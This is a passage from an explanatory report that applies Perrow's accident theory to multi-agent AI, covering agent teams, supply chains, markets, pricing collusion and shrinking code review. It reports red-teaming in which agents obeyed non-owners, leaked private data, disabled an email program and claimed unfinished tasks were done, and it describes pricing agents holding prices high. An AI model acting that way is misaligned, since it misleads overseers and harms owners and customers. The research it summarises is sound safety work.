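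Teams of agents with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on financial reasoning, which splits easily into parts. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39 and 70 percent. Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. These patterns are only tendencies, since the statistical model that Kim and colleagues built from their data explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance. The model did pick the best arrangement for 87 percent of the configurations they had held back to test it.

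### Perrow's dilemma in a team of agents

The experiments suggest that designers of agent teams face a version of Perrow's dilemma, the need for central and local control at once.

A coordinator can stop a worker's error before the others see it, but its own errors go to the whole team, which makes it a common-mode connection. Xie and colleagues planted their notice either in the coordinator or in one worker. In LangGraph, 100 percent of the team adopted the notice when it started with the coordinator, and 9.7 percent when it started with the worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100 and 15.9 percent.

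The low figures may overstate how well the coordinators stopped errors. In a team of four, the worker with the planted notice makes up 25 percent of the team. If the rate counts that worker, then in many runs the worker never used the notice, so the coordinator had nothing to stop.

Taken at face value, though, the rates imply that errors spread least in the star on average. If an error were equally likely to start with any of four agents, it would reach an average of about 32 percent of the team in the star, based on the LangGraph figures. The average would be 62.5 percent in a chain that always passed errors on, because an error that starts late has few agents left to affect, and 100 percent in a mesh that always did so. However, the star's worst case is as bad as the mesh's, and a coordinator that writes most of the messages may also make most of the mistakes.

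The chain has a different advantage, which is that errors spread more slowly than in a mesh, where every agent receives them at once. An error that starts with the first of four agents needs three hand-overs to reach the last, and a designer can put a check at each one. But when agents do the work, a chain adds only a few seconds of delay, so the checks would have to be automatic.

Perrow's case for local control has a parallel among AI agents. Kim and colleagues point out that agents in a team must compress what they know into messages, so a coordinator decides with less information than the worker had. The coordinator can notice that two workers disagree, but it may be unable to tell that a confident, well-worded report is based on an old file. This is consistent with the nearly complete success of the disguised claims in LangGraph.

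The Balanced setting suggests a partial solution. It doesn't change who makes decisions but gives extra scrutiny to claims from the most influential agents, and it did almost as well as Strict with about half the tokens. Xie and colleagues added just one check on the messages and didn't have to redesign the team, but they tested it on teams of four, with a falsehood that their knowledge base could expose.

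### Two weeks of trying to break agents

The experiments so far used short tasks and fixed roles. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup closer to daily use. Its six agents had e-mail accounts, lasting memory and a shared chat service, and could run commands on their own isolated machines. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail, a practice called red-teaming.

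The study presents eleven case studies of failure. In some, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information or spread unsafe practices to other agents. The case study on looping and wasted resources includes an exchange that ran for at least nine days. If each message in such an exchange prompts exactly one reply, the loop gain is 1, so the exchange neither grows nor dies out. The nine-day exchange was a loosely coupled failure because the owners had days to notice it and it mainly used up computing resources. The same loop could do more harm if each reply also placed an order or changed a setting.

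Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. One disabled its e-mail program to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the sensitive information was gone. An agent's report, like the valve lamp at Three Mile Island, is only an indirect measurement of what happened, and a second agent that relies on it can be misled as the operators were.

Agents also used their links to warn each other. Shapira and colleagues describe five further cases in which attempts to cause harm mostly failed, including one where agents coordinated over a suspicious request. Cutting the links would have removed that defence as well as the route by which unsafe habits spread.

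The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The participants set out to cause failures, and Shapira and colleagues then selected representative cases, so the same eleven case studies could have come from 50 attempts or 50,000. They chose this method deliberately, because a single counterexample is enough to show that a weakness exists. An owner deciding whether to connect an agent to a bank account would also need to know the failure rate.

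The agents were also less independent than the title suggests. People started most of the agents' actions, the scheduling software often failed, and the agents usually asked for instructions even after being told to act alone. Agents that need less prompting might fail less often through confusion, but people would be watching them less closely when they did fail.

### Whether stronger models correct more

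Companies have released newer models since these studies. LLaMA-3-70B dates from 2024, as does GPT-4o-mini, which Xie and colleagues used to check claims. Their paper doesn't name the model behind the agents. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems. The findings about layout are likely to hold for longer, because every agent in a mesh receives every message, whatever the model.

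Kim and colleagues found that performance rose with model capability in all five arrangements. This mostly shows that better models do better work. It doesn't establish that they catch more of one another's mistakes, which is a different skill from making fewer of their own.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that stronger models may be worse at correcting one another's errors. According to the paper, large models in a group reach near-total agreement and correct very little, while small ones stay more independent. It proposes that a more capable model writes a more persuasive justification, so the next model is more likely to defer to it. Jamshidi and colleagues provide mixed evidence. Chains that ended with the old LLaMA model had lower hallucination scores than chains that ended with GPT-5.3, but the GPT-5.3 chains were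 slightly more accurate.

A team of agents could become safer even if its members corrected each other less. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10 percent of tasks and a colleague catches half of them, leaving errors in 5 percent of tasks. A stronger model that makes errors in only 2 percent of tasks would do better even if its colleague caught none. But the remaining errors would be harder for people to find, because every agent would accept them.

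### What planted errors leave out

Planted errors are convenient to study because researchers know exactly what they are and where they started. Real errors are often vaguer, and they may start in several places at once, since agents running on the same model can make the same mistake without communicating. In that case, no way of connecting the agents would confine the error to one part of the team.

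In most of these tests the agents also produced text or code for a short task, so their errors had little chance to affect outside systems. The experiments therefore don't capture the feedback or the damage that such errors can cause. For example, a wrong address for a data source might return an error message, which would alert the team. It might also return the wrong data with no warning, or lead an agent to delete something.

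Xie and colleagues' evidence for "consensus inertia", a growing resistance to correction, does not show that errors become harder to correct. They counted the rounds of work that contained the error before anyone intervened, and the count rose from 1.0 with an early intervention to 3.9 with a late one. But an uncorrected error will appear in more rounds as time passes, even if it is just as easy to correct at the end. To show inertia, they would have to measure how often late corrections failed.

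The most important omission is that these experiments don't test for what Perrow called a system accident, which requires more than one fault. A single false statement that spreads along the message routes the system's designers built is only a cascade. A closer test would plant two or three faults in different agents, none of them dangerous alone, as at Knight Capital, and measure how often any agent notices the combination before acting.

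## Experiments with AI agents in markets and supply chains

In most of the experiments with planted errors, an agent's mistake changed nothing outside its team. In a supply chain or a market, others act on an agent's orders or prices, and the effects can return to that agent. Simulations of this feedback with language-model agents show when the agents amplify a disturbance and when they damp it. Inventory is the easiest place to start because the buffer is a countable stock of goods.

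### The beer game and the bullwhip effect

The beer game is a management exercise from the 1960s. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players can't talk to each other, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. Spare stock and unfilled orders both cost money, and the players try to keep the chain's total cost low.

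Players usually do badly because of the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely at each step up the chain. Suppose each player replaces what it has just sold and also tries to keep two weeks' sales in stock. Customers have been buying 4 cases a week and now buy 8. The retailer orders 8 cases to replace those it sold and 8 more because its target stock has risen from 8 to 16. The wholesaler sees orders jump from 4 to 16 and, by the same rule, orders 40. The distributor then orders 112 and the factory 328, so the increase triples at each step. If customers keep buying 8 cases, the retailer orders only 8 the following week, and the wholesaler, whose target has halved, orders nothing.

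The stock is a buffer, but rushing to refill it passes the disturbance up the chain. If the players spread the refilling over eight weeks, each step would multiply the first week's increase by only 1.25. Real players also face delays, and many forget about beer already on its way and order it again.

### Agents in the beer game

Long and colleagues gave all four roles to agents running on the same model. They ran each setup 30 times, for 25 weeks each, with identical customer demand, and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 cohorts.

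| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without any help, GPT-5 mini's average costs were 33 percent lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B's were 77 percent lower. The comparison is rough because these percentages imply different student averages, about 5,900 and 6,900. Older models' costs were roughly double the students'. Costs also varied widely between runs, and GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than the average student team's.

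*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025), an earlier article by the same team, reported savings of up to 67 percent and claimed in its summary that systems using advanced reasoning models "overcame the bullwhip effect". The 2026 paper reports savings of up to 80 percent but makes much more cautious claims about stability. Across 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in a given week hardly differed from run to run, while the distributor's and the factory's differed a great deal, and the differences grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip".

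They then held customer demand at 4 cases every week, which left no outside disturbance to amplify. Orders still varied between runs, most widely at the top of the chain. Small differences in the agents' decisions had created a disturbance, and the chain had amplified it.

Asking the model many times and taking the most common answer did not make its orders noticeably steadier when Long and colleagues tried it with 10 and 100 answers per decision. They conclude that the model lacks a sound ordering policy. It overreacts to shortages and neglects goods in transit, so many of its answers can repeat the same mistake.

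Limiting each agent to a fixed budget worked better. It cut the variation in Qwen-3 4B's costs from 26 to 12 percent of the average, and the cost of its worst run by 45 percent. The effect on its average cost is less clear, because the paper gives a saving of 3 percent in one place and 22 percent in another. A budget that is too tight would stop an agent from responding to a real rise in demand.

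Training gave the best results, but only when the four positions learned together. The trained model in the table was trained on the experience of all four, although each copy later acted on local information alone. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each position on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Separate companies would find separate training much easier because it doesn't require them to share data. Each company could improve its own agent by its own measure while making the whole chain less stable.

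Sharing information had mixed effects. Telling every agent what customers were buying that week cut costs by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. Adding a five-week history and an analysis helped an older model but distracted the more advanced ones, and sharing stock levels often made the bullwhip effect worse. People seem to respond differently to shared stock levels. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Croson and Donohue in which sharing them reduced the bullwhip effect among human players but didn't eliminate it.

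### Bubbles among simulated traders

Traders can also amplify a small change if they buy because a price has risen. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, tested language models in a classic experiment in which human traders often produce bubbles and crashes even though they know what the asset is worth. The survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) reports that each single-model market had 20 copies of one model. The agents did not reliably produce large bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's.

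Other simulations are designed to resemble a stock exchange more closely, with agents that read financial news and company reports. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) counts Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) among these. In its own year-long simulations, agents changed their trading style only partly as theories of human behavior predict, so evidence about human traders may not reliably predict how agents will behave.

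Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found that the choice of model can decide whether a bubble forms at all. Their market has six agents and runs for 50 periods. In each period, every agent forecasts the next price, and a formula sets the current one:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

In the price formula, 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 percent. If every agent forecasts a price of 60, the price is 60, which is also what the dividends are worth. The agents know the average dividend and the interest rate but not the formula.

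The formula creates a feedback loop. Suppose the price is above 60 and every agent forecasts that the gap between the price and 60 will be *g* times as large as the last one it saw. The new gap is then *g*/1.05 times the last, so it grows only if *g* is above 1.05. If agents forecast that the last price will continue, the gap shrinks by about 5 percent each period, so a bubble can form only if they forecast that the price will keep rising.

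Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value of 60, for at least three periods. In the original experiment with people, five of six groups produced one. Of the 15 models, four produced a bubble in every run, Qwen3-32B in 40 percent of runs, and ten in none. Three of those ten, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. The models that formed bubbles tended to have middling ability, enough to project a rising trend but not enough to settle on the asset's value.

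Among these experiments, the bubbles come closest to a runaway spiral. With OLMO-Think, prices peaked at about 954 on average. The experiment capped forecasts at 1,000, so the formula could not set a price above about 955. The cap stopped the climb, and it is unclear how much higher the agents would have pushed prices without it.

### When different models trade together

Saxena and colleagues also ran a market 50 times with one agent from each of six models. Only two of the models formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, yet 52 percent of the mixed markets had a bubble. Some of these markets stayed fairly calm for 25 periods before the bubble formed.

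In principle, one steady agent could prevent the bubble. Suppose five of six agents forecast a gap between the price and 60 that is 1.2 times the last one. If the sixth does the same, the gain is 1.2/1.05, or about 1.14, and the bubble grows. If the sixth always forecasts 60, the gain falls to 5/6 of that, about 0.95, and the bubble fades.

Saxena and colleagues added either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash as a sixth agent to a group of five that form bubbles. Both models started at 60 and then began to follow the trend. GPT-5 Mini did so cautiously and damped the swings. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the others' forecasts, which made the swings sharper and earned it an average of 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini.

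The scoring rule helps explain why neither stayed at 60. An agent earned points for forecasting the price accurately and got nothing if it missed by more than 7. An agent that forecast 60 when the price was 300 would have scored zero despite being right about the asset's value. Real investors can sometimes profit by betting against an overpriced asset, so this market may give agents too little reason to resist a bubble.

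### Shared information and correlated behavior

Agents can also act alike because they read the same information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which the price moves in proportion to the difference between buy and sell orders, divided by the number of agents. Copies of one model traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90.

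As language-model agents replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. In a market made up entirely of these agents, the price differed from the true value by an average of 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents damped disturbances by each buying when the price was too low and selling when it was too high.

Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With no other traders present, the average error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. Only 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral. Some of this may be because the agents were following instructions, since the comments told them to trade on the lower estimate.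 But the same agreement among agents that had kept the price accurate when their information was sound also held it at the wrong level when they were misled.

Their explanation is that shared mistakes don't cancel out. If *N* agents have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × [(1 − ρ)/*N* + ρ].

Adding agents averages out the variation that is independent between them, but not the variation they share. In a test of seven models on 64 invented trading situations, one model's variance was 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain however many agents were added. This implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.48 between agents, so a very large crowd of them would be only about as steady as two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a prediction market in which ten forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

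Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. If this is right, a company gains little protection by buying its agents from several suppliers, because the common-mode connection comes from traits that capable models share. But the evidence is thin. The seven models give 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the result looks more certain than it is. The paper lists only two models from each of four providers, which leaves very few pairs for judging the effect of a shared provider. The measure also counts sensible reactions to the same news as correlated behavior. Each simulated market contained only one type of model, so Ross and colleagues didn't test whether a mixture would have resisted the false comments better.

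### Pricing agents and stable high prices

Research on language-model pricing agents largely starts from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). In its main experiment, two GPT-4 agents each set the price for one firm over 300 periods. The agents could not communicate, but each received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers instructed them to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

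Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two instructions. With both, prices rose above the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. One instruction stressed profit and led to profits close to those of a monopoly. The other mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells more, and led to lower prices than the first. The researchers later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

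The agents' notes suggested that they were avoiding price wars. To test this, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war and reran the simulation from earlier points in the runs. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price up or down, but the response faded over several periods. This suggests a loop gain below 1, as in the earlier example of the two heater shops, where disturbances died out and the high price remained.

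Later studies found that high prices depend on how firms set up their agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and varied one feature at a time. "Patient" agents had instructions to value future profits. The Q-learning program in the table is simpler software that learns by trial and error which prices are profitable.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
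|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% if the program has stopped learning, 8% if it is still learning |
| One patient agent on a large model and one on a smaller version | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
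| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between agents in goals, data or type of software made high prices harder to sustain, but a difference in model size did not. In that case, the smaller model followed the larger one.

Mixing agents broke up coordination here, as it did in the trading experiments, but with the opposite effect on the public. Coordination among sellers raises prices for customers, whereas coordination among traders on an asset's true value keeps its price stable. A rule requiring a variety of models might therefore lower shop prices but make an asset market less predictable.

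Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, chose a market in which high prices should be especially hard to maintain. The products are identical, so the cheapest seller gets every customer, and most ordinary learning programs end up pricing near cost. Language-model agents kept prices high if they saw the full price history and chose a new price every period. Agents that saw summaries, and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods, moved towards cost when they competed with each other. (An ordinary learning program called UCB also kept prices near the ceiling when it played against itself, so high prices don't require a language model.)

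When the two kinds of agent competed, prices sometimes moved in cycles. One agent set a high price and the other undercut it. The first then briefly cut its own price to win customers before returning to the ceiling. These cycles could keep both sellers' prices above cost, but the cycles did not grow. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products limited competition in another way, by dividing the market between them.

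None of these pricing studies reports a runaway spiral like the one on Amazon in 2011, partly because the experimental rules discouraged or prevented very high prices. Fish and colleagues warned the agents against pricing above a stated ceiling, and Bichler and colleagues limited them to a fixed price range. The agents also had feedback that the booksellers' programs ignored. In Fish and colleagues' market, a firm that charged one and a half times the monopoly price would lose nearly all its revenue, and its agent would see the loss in the next period.

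### How far the simulations match real markets

Simulations have a great advantage over real events because researchers can run them again. After the flash crash, investigators had only one afternoon of trading to study and could not find out what would have happened without the large sale. Saxena and colleagues ran the same simulated market 50 times and found that it produced a bubble only about half the time. Someone who saw only one run might have concluded that the market was safe or that a bubble was inevitable.

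But these trading simulations leave out a main cause of the real crashes. In the E-Mini crash and the crypto liquidations, the loop gain rose because buyers withdrew, at least in the simple model given earlier. Ross and colleagues fix in advance how far an order moves the price, and Saxena and colleagues use a formula that always produces a price, so nobody in either simulated market can refuse to trade. Crashes caused by many similar agents leaving at once therefore remain largely untested in these simulations, and *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, calls them only "mechanistically plausible".

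Other simplifications make the simulated systems look more dangerous than real ones. In the simulations, no exchange halts trading, no wholesaler can phone the retailer to ask whether an order for ten times the usual amount is a mistake, and nobody corrects an absurd price by hand, as a seller did on Amazon. The experiments also count time in rounds rather than seconds, so they can measure loop gain but can't show whether a person would have had time to step in.

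The stakes and settings are also artificial. The agents lose points or imaginary money, and most of them sell one product or trade one asset. The beer game is a standard teaching exercise, so models may have learned about it in training and could incur higher costs in an unfamiliar supply chain.

The case of the book about flies left open whether an agent with general knowledge would have refused to follow a rival to an absurd price. The bubble experiments bear on that question. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash both started from the asset's correct value of 60, but abandoned it when the other agents pushed the price up. They earned more by forecasting the market price accurately, even when that price was wrong.

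## How much waiting and review organizations have removed

Researchers can't rerun a real organization as they can a simulated market, so they have to rely on observation. Software companies offer the most direct measurements of slack, because their tools record when someone proposes a change, who reviews it and when it is merged into the main code.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. It covers 196,212 pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague can review before they merge into the main code.

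| Measure | Before the push | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total changes, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and each reviewer's load doubled. He and colleagues estimate that AI use alone raised output by a factor of about 1.5, after allowing for whatever affected everyone in the same month.

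People approved about half of all changes without comment before and after the push, so the decline was in the share reviewed with comments. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect from agents. The reviewers' flat comment count looks like an early form of this failure.

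The total amount of careful review rose even though its share of changes fell. Multiplying each share by the volume of changes suggests that people commented on about two-thirds more changes than before (0.21 × 3.1 = 0.65, against 0.39). But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 = 0.99, against 0.11). At least about half of those got an automated review, since at most 16 percent of all changes had neither kind. The study did not measure how many errors the AI reviewers catch, so it is unclear how much protection they give. If they use the same model as the agent that wrote the code, they may miss the same errors.

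### Longer waits for some changes and none for others

AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9 percent more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the extra time probably went to reading, discussion and waiting rather than repairs.

The slowest changes give a better idea of the queue. Before the push, the slowest tenth of changes that received comments took more than about 63 hours from first work to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all changes, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed careful human review. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

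The earlier queue model assumed that no item leaves the queue before review, but this company shortened its queue by approving some changes automatically. Changes that still went through careful review spent longer in review than before, which gave people more time to notice a mistake. Automatically approved changes lost that time altogether. Whether coupling became tighter therefore depends on which changes were approved automatically, and a company average can't show that.

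### What a flat revert rate can rule out

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because something went wrong. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before, and the share did not rise when a developer started using AI. It should have risen if human reviewers had been catching many errors that now got through. The proportion of changes that merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent.

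He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes that followed soon after a change. Developers were about five percentage points more likely to submit a fix within a week of an AI-written change than within a week of another change. They were also about five points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were busier in general rather than repairing mistakes. By the end of the study the company labelled about 90 percent of its changes as AI-written, so this is good evidence that a company that cuts human review does not necessarily soon lose control of its software.

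The revert rate is much weaker evidence about rare, large failures. Suppose weaker review raises the chance that a change causes a severe outage from one in 50,000 to one in 10,000. A company that makes 10,000 changes a month would go from one severe outage every five months to one a month. Even if it reverted every change responsible, its revert rate would rise by only 0.008 of a percentage point. An outage as long as Amazon's in March 2026 might add only one revert to the count.

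Some faults also take years to cause harm. Knight Capital's Power Peg lay unused for nine years before it did any damage, and the data from this company end ten months after the push began. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts and quick fixes misses incidents and maintenance problems. An organization that treats the absence of disaster as evidence of safety has what *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* calls "false assurance from prior success."

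Code can also get worse without anyone reverting it. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) tracked software projects after they adopted coding agents. In projects with less developed practices for guiding the agents, quality measures worsened and showed little sign of returning to earlier levels. In projects with more developed practices, quality declined at first but the decline later eased, although better models may explain part of the difference. Poor code can make recovery from a failure harder because engineers have to understand a program before they can diagnose it.

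### Review in other projects

Studies of open-source software seem to disagree about how much review remains. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, and that merging agents' changes unreviewed was becoming less common.

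The way they count may explain part of the gap. *3100 Opinions* calculates a rate for each project first, so that the largest projects don't dominate. If nine small projects review all ten of their changes and one large project merges 1,000 without review, the typical project's rate of unreviewed merges is zero, but 92 percent of all changes went unreviewed. The projects that skipped review also seemed to do so selectively, merging 69 percent of agents' test changes without review but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes. Giving up slack this way is more careful than cutting review everywhere, provided that the projects judge the risks correctly.

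The studies' results on speed also conflict. *3100 Opinions* and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) both found that agents' changes merged faster than people's, while the software company study found the opposite. But merge times leave out rejected changes, and earlier research cited by He and colleagues found that projects accept agents' changes less often. Agents may also get simpler tasks. The company study compared changes of similar size by the same author, which is fairer, but it covers only one company.

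Automated reviewers don't seem to save much time either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that, at any given moment, changes reviewed by GitHub's Copilot were about 4 percent more likely to merge than changes it had not reviewed, but when a bot had written the change, the likelihood was 21.5 percent lower. In a 2026 LeadDev survey, 29 percent of respondents said reviews took longer with AI, while 24 percent reported saving time.

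AI companies may have removed more review than most organizations. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". That is one person's account, but the three also analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen, and that comments were far rarer on code from automated accounts. Comments per line is a crude measure, since an agent that writes wordier code lowers it even if reviewers work as before. Bodkin and colleagues also note that the measures Anthropic and OpenAI publish about automated research don't cover whether staff understand the results.

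### Releases and recovery time

Finished code usually waits again before a company releases it to users. A 2026 working paper by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The software vendor Hyrax, summarizing the paper in *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), reports that autonomous agents led to 741 percent more lines of code but only 20 percent more releases. If these figures are right, most of the extra speed did not reach users, and the steps before release still acted as a buffer. Hyrax concludes that review is the bottleneck, but testing, planning or a lack of demand for new versions could produce the same gap. Larger releases may be harder to diagnose when they fail because each contains more changes.

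There is much less field data on how long organizations take to recover. Dubach notes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, linked AI adoption to both higher throughput and greater instability. Greater instability means that releases cause more problems, but those problems don't necessarily last longer.

*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) estimates the effect by simulating a weak and a strong software team. AI-written code lengthened recovery by 45 percent in the weak team and 24 percent in the strong one, because failed releases contained more changes and because faults caused by AI took longer to diagnose. The strong team's release failure rate also rose, from 1.8 to 3.2 percent. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about diagnosis, so they are a hypothesis to test on real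 incidents.

*Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey by the consultancy EY, covers 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. About 65 percent said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, but only 6 percent reported being able to monitor, detect errors and recover across most or all of their agents. Even the 65 percent may be optimistic, since it is based on leaders' own claims and not on drills. EY also reports that 99 percent had an agent problem or near miss in the past year. That figure is a poor measure of danger because it includes mistakes that the organization blocked, and the survey did not measure severity.

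### How many organizations use agents

In EY's survey, 83 percent of organizations used agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as summarizing documents, and 41 percent let agents make or approve material business decisions. About a fifth let them initiate financial transactions, and a similar share let them sign contracts. A single adoption figure is a poor guide to coupling because an agent that summarizes documents affects coupling very differently from one that pays suppliers.

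The latest survey of British finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), found firms more cautious. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published it on 26 October. It had 196 respondents, of whom 105 completed the full survey, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Some 86 percent used AI, up from 75 percent in 2024, but the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys.

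Among the firms that completed the full survey, 80 percent had deployed agents. Most of these agents recommend actions, and people make and carry out decisions. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2 percent of respondents had agents with broad autonomy, which would be about two firms out of 105. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10 percent expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all bar AI from deciding trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. These firms say they have kept a human step in the decisions that matter most to market stability.

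The previous survey also produced a figure of 2 percent, but the two figures don't form a trend because the earlier one was a share of uses of AI, not of firms. If a firm had 50 uses of AI and one was fully autonomous, a share of uses would count one use in 50, while a share of firms would count the whole firm. The earlier survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. It found that 2 percent of uses had fully autonomous decision-making. Another 55 percent involved a degree of automated decision-making, as The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, which the survey defined by a need for "human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions".

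The 2026 survey's questions about suppliers come closer to measuring coupling. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 percent of reported relationships, and the three largest model suppliers for 54 percent. Firms rated many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. Perrow lists difficulty in finding a substitute as a sign of tight coupling. Firms also have limited means of spotting a shared fault early, since only 24 percent said they understood their third-party systems in depth and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. The 79 and 54 percent figures count relationships, so they don't show how many firms would have to stop work if one provider failed.

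### What financial authorities have seen and what they expect

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee monitors threats to the British financial system and publishes its view twice a year. Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) covers common providers, similar trading strategies and the control of agents. The committee has observed something relevant to each topic, but much of what it observed did not involve agents in finance.

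The committee considers that AI is already deepening the connections between firms through common providers. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent outages in Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to depend on one supplier. Such outages are good evidence of a common-mode connection, but like the AWS outage of 2025, they can happen whether or not the customers use agents.

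The correlated trading the committee has observed came from hedge funds, many of which borrow heavily to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market intelligence suggested that French bond yields rose partly because these funds were reducing their debts, although the effects on other markets were limited. The committee does not attribute this trading to AI. The episode shows that traders can move together without sharing a model, so an increase in correlated trading after firms adopt agents would not by itself prove that the agents caused it.

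Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the committee's concern that trading agents at different institutions could react to similar information and amplify price swings and cash shortages. The simulations by Ross and colleagues make this plausible. But fewer than one firm in ten expects to let agents trade, so there is little such trading to observe yet.

The committee's discussion of controlling agents refers to real incidents outside finance. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* reports that at one meeting the committee discussed AI systems that had behaved unexpectedly in tests, and gives the attack on Hugging Face as the best-known case. The committee treated these incidents as a reason for financial firms to prepare for attacks and breakdowns. That is sensible, but the incidents occurred in test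 environments, and banks have different controls.

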